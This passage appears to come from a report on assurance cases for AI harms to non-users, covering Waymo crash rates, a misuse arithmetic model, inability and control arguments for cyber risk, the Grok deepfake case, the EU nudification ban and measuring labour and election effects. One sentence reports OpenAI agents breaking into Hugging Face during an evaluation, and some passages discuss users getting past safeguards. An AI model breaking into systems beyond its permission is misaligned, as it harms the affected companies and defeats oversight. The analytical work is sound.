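Rates per mile also leave out any growth in traffic. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, so the service may well put more cars on the road than it takes off. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, which it considers unrealistic.

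Whether robotaxis reduce injuries depends on how much human driving they replace. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so 100 robotaxi miles bring about as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. If half of those 100 miles are empty, injury crashes still fall as long as the 50 miles with passengers replace more than 18 miles of human driving. For pedestrian crashes, the threshold is about 8 miles. Most cities would probably meet this condition, though the crash data do not include how passengers would otherwise have travelled.

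### What made the measurement possible

Waymo could produce these figures because four conditions were met, only one of which it supplied itself. One is that the harm is easy to see: an injured pedestrian is in the street beside a car that carries the company's name and cameras, and someone calls an ambulance.

The law also requires a report, so a company cannot choose which crashes to disclose. This requirement works only if the regulator enforces it. NHTSA reached a consent order with Waymo's former rival Cruise after Cruise failed to report fully on the crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The design of the reporting form also affects how usable the data are. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because several companies could report the same crash, and companies had completely blacked out some descriptions. They consider their method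 of reading every report unsustainable as fleets grow, and want NHTSA to collect data that researchers can analyse as soon as they download it.

Waymo itself supplies the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the company's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but that crashes per mile fell. Without the mileage, the city would have seen only the increase in crashes. No national rule requires companies to publish mileage figures, and the other companies release few or none, so Waymo's good results cannot be assumed to hold for them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark, while Cruise's was much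 higher.

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports. But this comparison cannot show whether a fleet is safe. Rear-end collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those in its human benchmark, yet Waymo had roughly half as many rear-end collisions as the benchmark. Their share is higher because Waymo's other crashes were even further below the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its miles by month, by place and by whether a human was supervising.

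The last condition is a human baseline. States collected police reports and estimates of miles driven, so Waymo's researchers could estimate how human drivers would have done on the same streets. Few other AI products replace an activity that public authorities have counted so carefully. If the developer of an image generator learned of 7 women whose colleagues had used it to make sexual pictures of them, the developer would have no police records from which to calculate a baseline like Waymo's 93.

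## Arguing that users will not harm others with the system

People can use an AI system to write scam letters to pensioners, find a flaw in a hospital's software or turn a colleague's photograph into pornography, and the victims may never find out which system was involved. An assurance case that covers these victims has to predict what users will try to do and how much the system will help them do it.

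### From requests to victims

Of all the requests a system receives, some are abusive. Some of those get past the safeguards, some of the resulting outputs lead to harm, and each success may hurt one person or many. To find how much harm the system adds, the author of the case multiplies these quantities and subtracts what the same users would have done by other means:

added victims = (requests × abusive share × share that gets through × share that leads to harm × victims per success) − victims the same users would have harmed anyway

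Suppose 0.1% of the requests to a chatbot are abusive, or 1,000 in every million. The safeguards miss a tenth of these, and a fifth of the outputs they miss lead to harm, so 2% of abusive requests, or 20 in every million requests overall, lead to harm. If each of those 20 harms three people, there are 60 victims per million requests. At 100 million requests a day, that is 6,000 victims daily, although the developer could truthfully report that 99.998% of requests lead to no harm.

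If a third of the 6,000 people harmed through the chatbot each day would have suffered the same harm through another tool, the chatbot adds 4,000 victims a day. The assurance case should give both numbers. The smaller number helps a regulator decide whether restricting the chatbot would reduce harm. The larger one matters because a woman shown in a fabricated picture is harmed just as much if her colleague could have made it with another tool.

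The table shows what a developer can observe if the system runs on its own computers.

| Quantity | Value in the example | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 million a day | An exact count |
| Abusive share | 0.1% | An estimate that misses requests that look innocent |
| Share that gets through | 10% | Test results and audits of past conversations |
| Share that leads to harm | 20% | Very little, because the harm happens elsewhere |
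| Victims per success | 3 | Very little |
| Victims harmed anyway | 2,000 a day | Nothing directly |

Abusive requests are hard to count because whether a request is abusive often depends on the user's purpose. A fraudster's letter can read exactly like one from a real bank, and a burglar and a security engineer may ask the same question about a lock.

Testers can estimate the share of harmful requests that get through by sending the system abusive requests and counting how many it refuses, but this doesn't account for users who try again. If the safeguards stop 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting through at least once. The case should therefore give the failure rate per determined user as well as per request. These rates can also rise suddenly if someone publishes a way around the safeguards.

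An audit of real conversations avoids some of these problems but needs a large sample. In the example, 100 harmful outputs per million requests get through. A reviewer who reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, each with one request, would find one harmful output on average and has a 37% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, the reviewer would need to read 30,000 conversations with no harmful outputs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 100 per million. A rate just below that limit would still mean almost 10,000 harmful outputs a day at this chatbot's volume.

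The number of victims per successful misuse is the least stable figure. A fabricated picture usually shows one person, while an attack on a payroll company may expose thousands. An average of three could come from a thousand small frauds and one very large attack, and a developer that learned of only a few dozen cases would probably miss the large one. Estimating each kind of abuse separately makes more sense than publishing one figure for "misuse".

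### The argument from inability

A developer can skip most of this arithmetic if its model cannot do the harmful task at all, because one zero factor makes the whole product zero. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. The paper calls it an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system cannot do the task even with every safeguard removed.

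The main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it, one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen before. These two categories cover every possible attack by definition, so the template needs no evidence that they do.

For conventional attacks, the developer starts with risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model does not make this person as capable as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

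Evaluators cannot test a model's hacking ability on a real power station, so they use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. One set of exercises tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. They also need evidence that they got the model's best performance, for example by giving it tools and extra training. An independent reviewer should read the transcripts.

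Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters for this part of the argument. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose exercises the model does badly on. A hostile state may hold a private collection of software flaws and use it to train the model further than the evaluators could. The developer can set the pass mark well below the level that would cause concern, to leave a margin for later improvements.

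The claim about novel attacks needs different evidence, because a developer cannot write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined. The developer presents its arrangements for monitoring how people use the model and what attackers are doing elsewhere, a procedure for revising the case when something new appears, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. The defeaters are that an attack may spread faster than anyone can react and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. The emergency plan is also of little use for a model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

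Even if every claim holds, the template misses an important way to harm non-users because it considers only whether the model makes an attacker more skilled. A competent fraudster could use the model to send a hundred times as many convincing emails, and might have a hundred times as many victims, without gaining any skill. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks to further research, along with attacks by AI systems acting on their own and probabilities for each claim.

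### When the model is able

Inability arguments have quickly become harder to make. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues could describe autonomous attacks as speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. This is direct evidence of what the agents could do, so a developer of such agents can hardly argue that they lack the ability to attack a company. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission in May about the threat to cybersecurity, and that MEPs called the EU "ill-equipped" for tools such as Anthropic's Mythos, though this is a political judgement and not a measurement.

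A developer with a capable model has to rely instead on what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, that the system cannot do the harmful task given its existing safeguards. This is much harder to support than a claim of inability, which can be tested on a fixed set of problems, because users look for weaknesses in the safeguards and tell each other what they find. The developer also has to estimate the other quantities in the chain, which it could ignore when one of them was close to zero.

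A developer can still make a good argument that a weak model or a narrow product cannot be used for a particular harm. For example, a system that can only transcribe speech cannot produce a fake photograph. A developer can also deliberately limit a model's abilities by removing material from its training data, but must then show that users cannot easily restore those abilities.

### Capabilities and hazards

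Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, make a more basic objection, that safety cases for advanced AI models concentrate on what a model can do, whereas safety engineering begins with the system in its context and the hazards it presents there. They use ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. By these definitions, a model's ability to find flaws in software is only the start of an analysis, because how much harm it does depends on who has access to the model, which systems they can reach, and how quickly the owners of those systems repair them.

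They also ask who decides when something counts as a hazard. If a model pursuing the wrong goal counted as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, the definition would leave out most of the 6,000 daily victims in the example above.

A more specific criticism, from Feakins and colleagues, is that the template places evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. They are right, and the gap is in the reasoning as well as the diagram. The monitoring arrangements and emergency plan show that the developer intends to respond, but the claim is about risk. An argument would have to compare how long the developer takes to notice and stop an attack with how long the attack takes to do serious damage. If the developer takes two days and the attack takes six hours, the claim would be false even if all the documents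 were in order.

The template answers part of the critique. Its risk models already include an attacker, a method and a target, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the "threat models" in this literature seem analogous to hazardous events. Goemans and colleagues present their template as a proof of concept and write that a real case should specify how the developer will release the model. The objection is stronger against the tests than against the risk models, because a score on a capture-the-flag exercise contains no information about hospitals or their patients.

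The alternative that Feakins and colleagues sketch has a similar weakness. Its main claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it lists the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as one of its two "hazardous events", although a capability is not an event. Its advantage is that it requires controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For an image generator, the argument would have to cover the choice of training data and the design of the product as well as the filter that checks each request.

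For such a product, it is important to define the hazard as an event, such as "a user turns a photograph of an identifiable person into a sexual image, and other people see it." This definition helps the author consider where the photographs come from and who sees the results. Defining the hazard as a capability, such as "the model can produce realistic nudity," could also cover legitimate uses like medical illustration.

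### Grok and the undressing of strangers

Grok is xAI's chatbot, built into the social network X. Its image tool, Grok Imagine, launched in July 2025, and by the turn of the year news organisations were reporting that users had made millions of sexualised pictures of real people with Grok. Users could find photographs on X and share the results there, so a capability that might have done limited damage in a research laboratory became dangerous to anyone who had posted a picture of herself.

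Estimates of the scale differ. Bryant, in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, reports that the rate at one point exceeded 6,000 sexualised images an hour. Eunews cites an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 3 million sexually explicit images in eleven days, as well as 20,000 showing the sexual abuse of children. The 3 million figure averages about 11,000 an hour, so the two sources probably define the images differently or cover different periods.

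Outsiders could try to count the images because Grok's replies on X were publicly visible, as PBS notes. If the same people had used a private app, only its developer could have counted them. Neither estimate gives the number of victims, because one woman may appear in 200 pictures and a single picture may show several people.

A developer's own logs contain more, including the uploaded photograph, the request, the output or refusal, and the account. The developer can use them to count sexualised outputs and find the accounts that make the most. But the logs do not show whether the woman in the photograph agreed, and they may leave doubt about whether she is an adult. Once the user has saved the picture, the logs also cannot show whether he deleted it or sent it to her employer. Unusually, X could follow at least part of what happened next, because many of the pictures appeared on its own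 network.

Surveys can measure harm by asking the people who may have suffered it. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* cites a 2025 study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL in 11 countries. The study estimated that 1 in 25 children had disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes. This figure can't show how much of the harm came from any one product, because a child will rarely know which app a classmate used. Like a developer's record of complaints, it also omits children who never found out about the deepfakes.

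### What the regulators found

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation in January 2026 and published its findings in June. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) found that X and xAI broke federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy harms. Many of the deepfakes targeted women and children.

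The legal news site Mondaq reports that the companies did not finish the privacy impact assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the launch and two months into the investigation. Even then, the regulator found that the assessment "did not accurately reflect" the risks. The misuse was foreseeable, because some other apps already existed solely to undress people in photographs.

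During the investigation, the companies added safeguards and began searching their platforms for such images to remove them. They also promised the commissioner quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence that the safeguards work, until they have fully resolved the problem. The commissioner has to rely on this promise because Canadian law does not let him issue orders. An assurance case would have required much of the promised evidence before the launch.

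Ireland's data protection regulator also opened an inquiry into whether X had complied with European privacy rules, and Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, has published an update on its investigation of Grok. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave British police guidance on new offences that cover the tools themselves.

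### The European ban

According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's AI Act until recently let developers decide whether to include fabricated intimate images among the risks they assessed, and the relevant duties applied only to image systems based on the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added an outright prohibition, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the market if the system's purpose is to make such material. The same applies if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse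 that comes to light. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the material.

The second condition is close to a claim in an assurance case. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, and withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification. The preamble mentions training data, refusals, filters, limits on use and procedures for removing material, so a developer can argue from several layers of protection. The developer cannot defend inadequate safeguards by saying that users broke its terms of service, because the test includes foreseeable misuse.

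The law does not specify how much reduction is sufficient. If the developer in the invented example improved its safeguards so that they missed 1% of abusive requests instead of 10%, daily victims would fall from 6,000 to 600. If the service then grew tenfold, daily victims would return to 6,000 even though the safeguards worked as well as before. The preamble refers to the likelihood "in each specific case", which is a rate, so an assurance case should also set a limit on the total. The European Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that may clarify the standard, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

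Compliance with the ban would also leave some victims unprotected. The preamble excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A man could therefore generate a picture of a colleague in her underwear and send it round the office without the generator's developer having broken this rule. Her humiliation might be nearly as great as if the picture were one the ban covers. A case that claims only "the system complies with Article 5" does not address this harm, so its author should define the harm from her point of view and treat the law as a minimum.

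Testing the safeguards against child abuse material could be a crime, because evaluators have to try to make the system produce it to find out how often it does. The preamble accepts legitimate testing where national law provides a defence. A developer in a country without one may have to rely on indirect evidence, such as checks of the training data and tests with lawful images. Its assurance case should explain why the results of these tests also apply to child abuse material.

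The ban may also weaken a developer's argument that users "would only have used another app", because that argument depends on those apps staying available. If the authorities close them, more of the remaining harm is due to the general-purpose products. The fines may not be enough to close them. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that a large company risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a small company's maximum is the lower of the two. For an undressing app with a turnover of €1 million, the maximum is €70,000.

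The argument is hardest to make for models that anyone can download. A developer that runs its own service can look for misuse, close accounts and quickly fix a filter. After an open release, it sees none of the requests and cannot change downloaded copies, so the regulation considers the method of release when judging what corrections are reasonable. That is fair to the developer but does not protect the person depicted in an image. The case for an open release therefore has to rest almost entirely on what the model cannot do and how much work it would take to change that.

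## Measuring diffuse effects on society

A robotaxi crash or a fabricated picture harms particular people, even if nobody has counted them. A diffuse effect, such as a fall in wages or in public trust, is visible only as a difference between what happened to a population and what would have happened without the system. Few developers have as good a baseline for what would have happened as Waymo had from police records. To measure a diffuse effect, developers have to decide what to count, find a baseline when nearly everyone is exposed to AI, estimate how much of the effect comes from each company's products, and wait for the effect to appear.

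### Deciding what to count

Suppose the developer of an office assistant wants to claim that its product does not harm workers. Harm could mean fewer jobs, less hiring, lower pay or worse promotion prospects, and one of these can worsen while another does not. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts get emphasis and how people measure success. A developer that chooses the measure can therefore largely determine the result.

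Two American studies of AI and the labor market reached almost opposite results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of workers up to June 2026. It found that employment of people aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Firms adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, not through base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, covered 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found that real pay growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower where workers used AI heavily, but detected no effect on employment.

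Both could be right, because they measured different groups. Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, where a drop in hiring of 23-year-olds can easily go unnoticed in the overall figures. But a developer that tracked only total employment by occupation, or only the base pay of young workers, would have found no problem. A usable claim has to specify the outcome, the group and the period, such as the number of people aged 22–25 working in customer service in a given state over the next two years.

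Trust is harder to define. A survey might show that the share of people who trust online video fell from 60% to 45%. If more of the videos are now fake, some of that fall reflects good judgement and can hardly be blamed on a developer. An assurance case would need a measure that separates justified from unjustified doubt, perhaps the number of real videos people reject when asked to sort real from fake.

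### Finding a baseline when nearly everyone is exposed

Non-users are not a valid baseline for measuring the effects of AI when its use by some people changes outcomes for others. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs. Half of them use AI to write their applications and get 300 of the jobs, while the other half get 200. Users have a 60% success rate and non-users 40%, so the tool appears to help users by 20 percentage points and harm nobody. Without it, each half would have got about 250 jobs, so users gained only about 10 points and non-users lost about 10. The comparison hides this loss because it treats the non-users' 40% success rate as what would have happened without the tool.

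The error can also go the other way. If translators who use AI cut their rates and everyone else has to match them, users and non-users will earn the same per word. A comparison between them would show no effect even if the rate had fallen by 30%.

Statisticians call this problem interference. The usual remedy is to compare whole labour markets or towns, some with a lot of AI use and some with little, so that winners and losers fall inside the same unit. But places without AI are becoming rare. An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025. A town where nobody used them would probably be unusual in other ways too.

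Researchers therefore tend to compare groups with more and less exposure to AI. This comparison misses any effect that AI has on both groups equally, and movement between the groups can look like job loss. Suppose programming and nursing would each have had 1,000 young workers, but 100 people who would have become programmers become nurses instead. Programming then has 900 young workers and nursing has 1,100, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. Some of the 19% gap in the payroll data could have arisen this way. That would still matter to the people who wanted to be programmers, but it would be a different harm from unemployment.

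### Dividing an effect among many systems

An assurance case covers one system, but most diffuse effects come from many systems. For example, a man with a walking frame might stop going to the shops once there are more than 250 delivery robots on the pavements. If four companies run 100 robots each, he stays at home, and he would still stay at home if any one company withdrew, because 300 robots would remain. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own fleet makes no difference to him, even though the four fleets together keep him indoors.

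Other ways of dividing the blame give other answers. If the companies arrived one after another, the third is wholly responsible because it took the total from 200 to 300. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each company's contribution over every possible order of arrival, which gives each a quarter of the blame. These rules are all conventions rather than measurements, and a company left to choose will prefer the one that gives it zero. Its assurance case should state which rule it used and also report the joint effect, which may require the city to collect fleet sizes from every company.

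The labour studies have the same limitation. Edlich and Slok measured exposure with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, but occupations that use Claude heavily probably also make heavy use of rival products. They therefore estimated an effect of AI in general, and nobody could work out Anthropic's share from it.

### Waiting for the effect to appear

A firm that stops hiring junior accountants may not notice any shortage of senior ones for ten years. The young people affected may not recognize the effect at once either, since a slow start to a career looks much like bad luck. By the time the effect is measurable, the developer will have replaced the AI model many times.

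Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no consensus on when AI use became widespread. They quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. If he is right, researchers who date exposure from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 have included three years of almost no effect in their averages. Fairlie and Wu avoided choosing a single starting date by comparing 2026 with the previous four years.

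An author can measure an early sign of harm instead of the final outcome. Hiring is a reasonable early sign of harm to careers, because firms may cut hiring before they lay anyone off. But the case then needs an argument that the early sign predicts the harm, because a young person who misses one job and finds a similar one three months later may have lost very little.

### How large an effect has to be before anyone detects it

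Even with a clear outcome, a clean baseline and only one system, small effects are very hard to detect. Suppose two regions each have 100,000 non-users and an expected 200 cases a year of some harm, such as hospital treatment for anxiety. The system is deployed in only one region. If cases are independent, each yearly count has a standard deviation of about √200, or 14, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(200 + 200), or 20.

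Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To meet both conditions, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

smallest detectable rise = 2.8 × 20 = 56 cases, or 28% of 200

A 10% rise would add only 20 cases, and the comparison would have about a one in six chance of detecting it. Among 50 million people with the same underlying rate, a 10% rise would add 10,000 cases every year.

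To detect a 10% rise with 80% power, the expected number of cases in each region, *n*, would have to satisfy 0.1*n* = 2.8 × √(2*n*). This gives about 1,568 cases, or 784,000 people per region. Detecting a 5% rise would take four times as many people. The researchers could instead watch the original regions for almost eight years, but most AI products change within eight months.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that cases occur independently and that the regions differ only in whether they have the system. Both assumptions will often be false. If the harm comes in groups of four, as when an office closes and four people fall ill, the standard deviation doubles and the smallest detectable rise becomes 56%. If a car factory closes in one region, or its hospitals change how they record anxiety, the resulting difference in rates has nothing to do with AI. Counting more people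 in the same two regions does not fix this second problem. Spreading them over, say, eight towns with the system and eight without is better, because the differences among similar towns show how much the rate varies for other reasons.

### What developers publish

Developers' own reports provide little of the evidence that such comparisons need. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released their models and 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Independent evaluators alone produced 211 of the later sources. The paper scored each source from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context) on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people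 who prepare data and moderate content.

Developers scored 0.77 on average and independent evaluators 2.64. The gap is real, since it appeared in all seven topics, but the search method probably widened it. The researchers searched for outside studies topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a paper on bias would naturally cover bias in detail. A developer's report, which covers a whole model, scored zero for every topic it skipped.

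Data and moderation labour appeared in only 15 of the 186 developer reports (8%). Outsiders can do little to fill this gap because only the developer knows how many people it hired, where, and for which tasks. Environmental reporting, by contrast, was fairly common in earlier years but fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests that developers were able to do it but stopped wanting to. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is only one of ten interviews, but it is consistent with the decline in reporting.

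Reuel and colleagues scored whether developers reported something, without judging whether the method was sound. They also excluded effects on people and society, such as those on trust, inequality and employment, because these depend on how others deploy the model. A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven topics without any evidence about the diffuse effects that an assurance case would need to cover.

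### The missing white-collar jobs

The most prominent recent estimate of a diffuse effect came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. They think employers never hired for these jobs, which would explain why there was no wave of layoffs.

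The estimated gap in white-collar employment depends heavily on the baseline, which is a trend line drawn through the years before the pandemic. The gap is about 4.5% of expected employment and has built up over roughly seven years. It would vanish if white-collar growth would have slowed by two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for some other reason. A second comparison does not rely on the trend line and also points to a change specific to office work. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

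That something may not be AI, or not only AI. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Both came within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so a national trend can't separate the effects of the three. The Burning Glass Institute was less cautious in the report's subtitle, which begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

Comparisons between groups are more informative. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI is common, the entry-level share of advertised vacancies in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their gap for young workers remained when they excluded technology firms and when they adjusted for exposure to rising interest rates. It also widened, from 16% in the November 2025 version of the paper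 to 19% in August 2026. This counts against interest rates as the full explanation. But the pattern weakened when they accounted for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap was larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have estimated a causal effect.

Fairlie and Wu used a national survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. These findings and those of the payroll study can both be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in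 a café lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The survey also covered a limited number of recent graduates, so it could have missed a modest rise for the reasons given in the two-region example.

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations. They do not show what share of the 1.5 million jobs AI accounts for, and no developer could calculate its own part. That figure is therefore weak evidence against any particular product, but a developer also cannot cite Fairlie and Wu to show that its product is harmless.

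*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its main partners. AI companies might prefer a small estimate, while a group that funds retraining has a reason to prefer a large one, so the sponsors' interests do not settle the matter either. A reviewer would do better to ask for the trend line and redraw it.

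### Undisclosed AI in election advertising

Researchers counted AI-made advertisements directly in the 2026 American midterm elections, which avoids arguments over trend lines but does not measure the ads' effect. The tally in the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) rose from 33 in May to 164 in early September, and 69% of the 164 had no disclaimer about AI. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the project had found 220 by mid-October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of the videos had no disclosure. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that spending had been over 3,000 times higher than in the 2024 cycle.

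The project finds these advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and having its staff look out for images that seem artificial. It acknowledges that its total is an undercount. The share without a disclaimer is probably too low as well, because advertisements with disclaimers are much easier to find. Of the September total, about 51 had disclaimers and 113 did not. If the staff had found every advertisement with a disclaimer but only half of those without, the true share without one would be 82%. Some of the growth since May may also come from the staff getting better at finding these advertisements.

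None of this shows whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote or beliefs. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote in October that their electoral and social impact was yet to be seen, and counting more advertisements would not have revealed it. Campaigns spend most where races are close, so comparing places with many and few such advertisements would mostly compare close races with safe ones. The right baseline is also unclear, because without AI most of these campaigns would have run some other advertisement, perhaps with actors or a misleadingly edited clip. The harm from using AI is only the difference between the effects of the two advertisements.

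The count also combines very different videos. A deepfake of a candidate confessing to something she never did could deceive voters and injure her reputation, while an artificial sunset behind a slogan would probably do neither. The number of undisclosed videos is quite a good measure of transparency, but an author who used it to measure deception would be changing the claim.

### Claims a developer can still support

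No one can currently show that an AI product does not harm the labour market, but it is possible to support narrower claims, some of which are useful.

A developer can put an upper bound on its contribution to a diffuse harm. For example, a translation tool might handle 30 million words a year in a language pair for which people are still paid to translate a billion. Even if all 30 million words would otherwise have gone to human translators, the tool has taken less than 3% of the work. The developer can support this figure with its own usage records and an industry survey, without knowing what each customer would have done. However, the bound covers only lost work. A cheap tool can also lower the rate for words it never translates, because clients mention it when they negotiate. And even if the bound for each tool is small, 20 such tools could together take a large share of the work.

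A comparison can also give a bound. If the two regions in the earlier example each recorded 200 cases, the developer might report finding no effect. But the 95% interval would still include a rise of about 20%, or 20,000 extra cases a year among 50 million people. An honest developer would state the 20% bound in the claim, rather than "no significant difference", so that a reviewer can decide whether it is small enough.

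A developer can also claim that a named mechanism is absent. The developer of a video generator could argue that its product will not make a realistic video of any candidate on the ballot, and support this with tests of the kind used for other misuse. The claim rules out one route by which the generator could affect an election. It leaves others open, such as invented crowds or fake news footage, so its value depends on how completely the developer has listed the routes. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes an audit method that could help with this list. Auditors interview a project's staff and record its theory of change, the steps by which the project is supposed to produce its benefits. Züger and colleagues developed the method mainly for projects that claim to serve the public good, but an auditor could ask for the steps to a harm in the same way, and then look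 for evidence on each step. They also doubt that anyone can weigh AI's environmental benefits against its burdens on a global scale, and prefer to analyse uses case by case.

When a product's effect on a harm is unknown, the developer can commit to detecting an effect of a stated size. For example, it might claim that if its product raised the harm by 10% in the towns where it operates, its study would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise within a year. A reviewer can check this claim before launch by taking several years of old records, adding an artificial 10% rise to some towns, and measuring how often the proposed method detects it. The claim describes the study's sensitivity and does not show that the product is safe, but it prevents a common abuse, in which a company runs a study too small to find anything and presents the result as reassurance. The developer must also justify the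 10%, because a commitment to detect only a doubling of the harm would be of little use.

The upper bound is usually the most useful of these claims, because it limits the harm itself. The absence of a mechanism limits one part of the harm, and the commitment limits only how long the harm can go unnoticed.

### Designing a better comparison

A developer has an advantage over outside researchers because it decides where and when to release its product. Suppose it plans to launch a hiring tool in 16 towns. It could randomly choose eight for a January launch, launch in the other eight a year later, and use the later towns as the baseline for the earlier ones. Random selection matters because a company would otherwise start in the towns with the strongest economies, where employment would have grown anyway. The comparison is still useful even though rival products may already be in use in all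 16 towns, because it estimates what one more product adds, and an assurance case for that product needs that estimate.

Staggered releases work best for products tied to a place. The towns compared should be far apart, because someone who loses a job in one town may take one in the next. A one-year gap between releases will not reveal an effect that takes ten years to appear. Launching a chatbot everywhere on the same day provides no evidence of this kind.

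A change in the law may provide a natural experiment where nobody planned one. More than 30 American states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most require a disclaimer, and the rules differ between states. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork for the many advertisements without disclosures. Researchers could compare voters' trust in states that adopted a disclaimer rule with trust in states that had not yet done so. This comparison would measure the effect of disclaimers, and only indirectly the effect of the advertisements.

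The standard method for such comparisons is difference-in-differences, which Edlich and Slok and Fairlie and Wu both used:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group)

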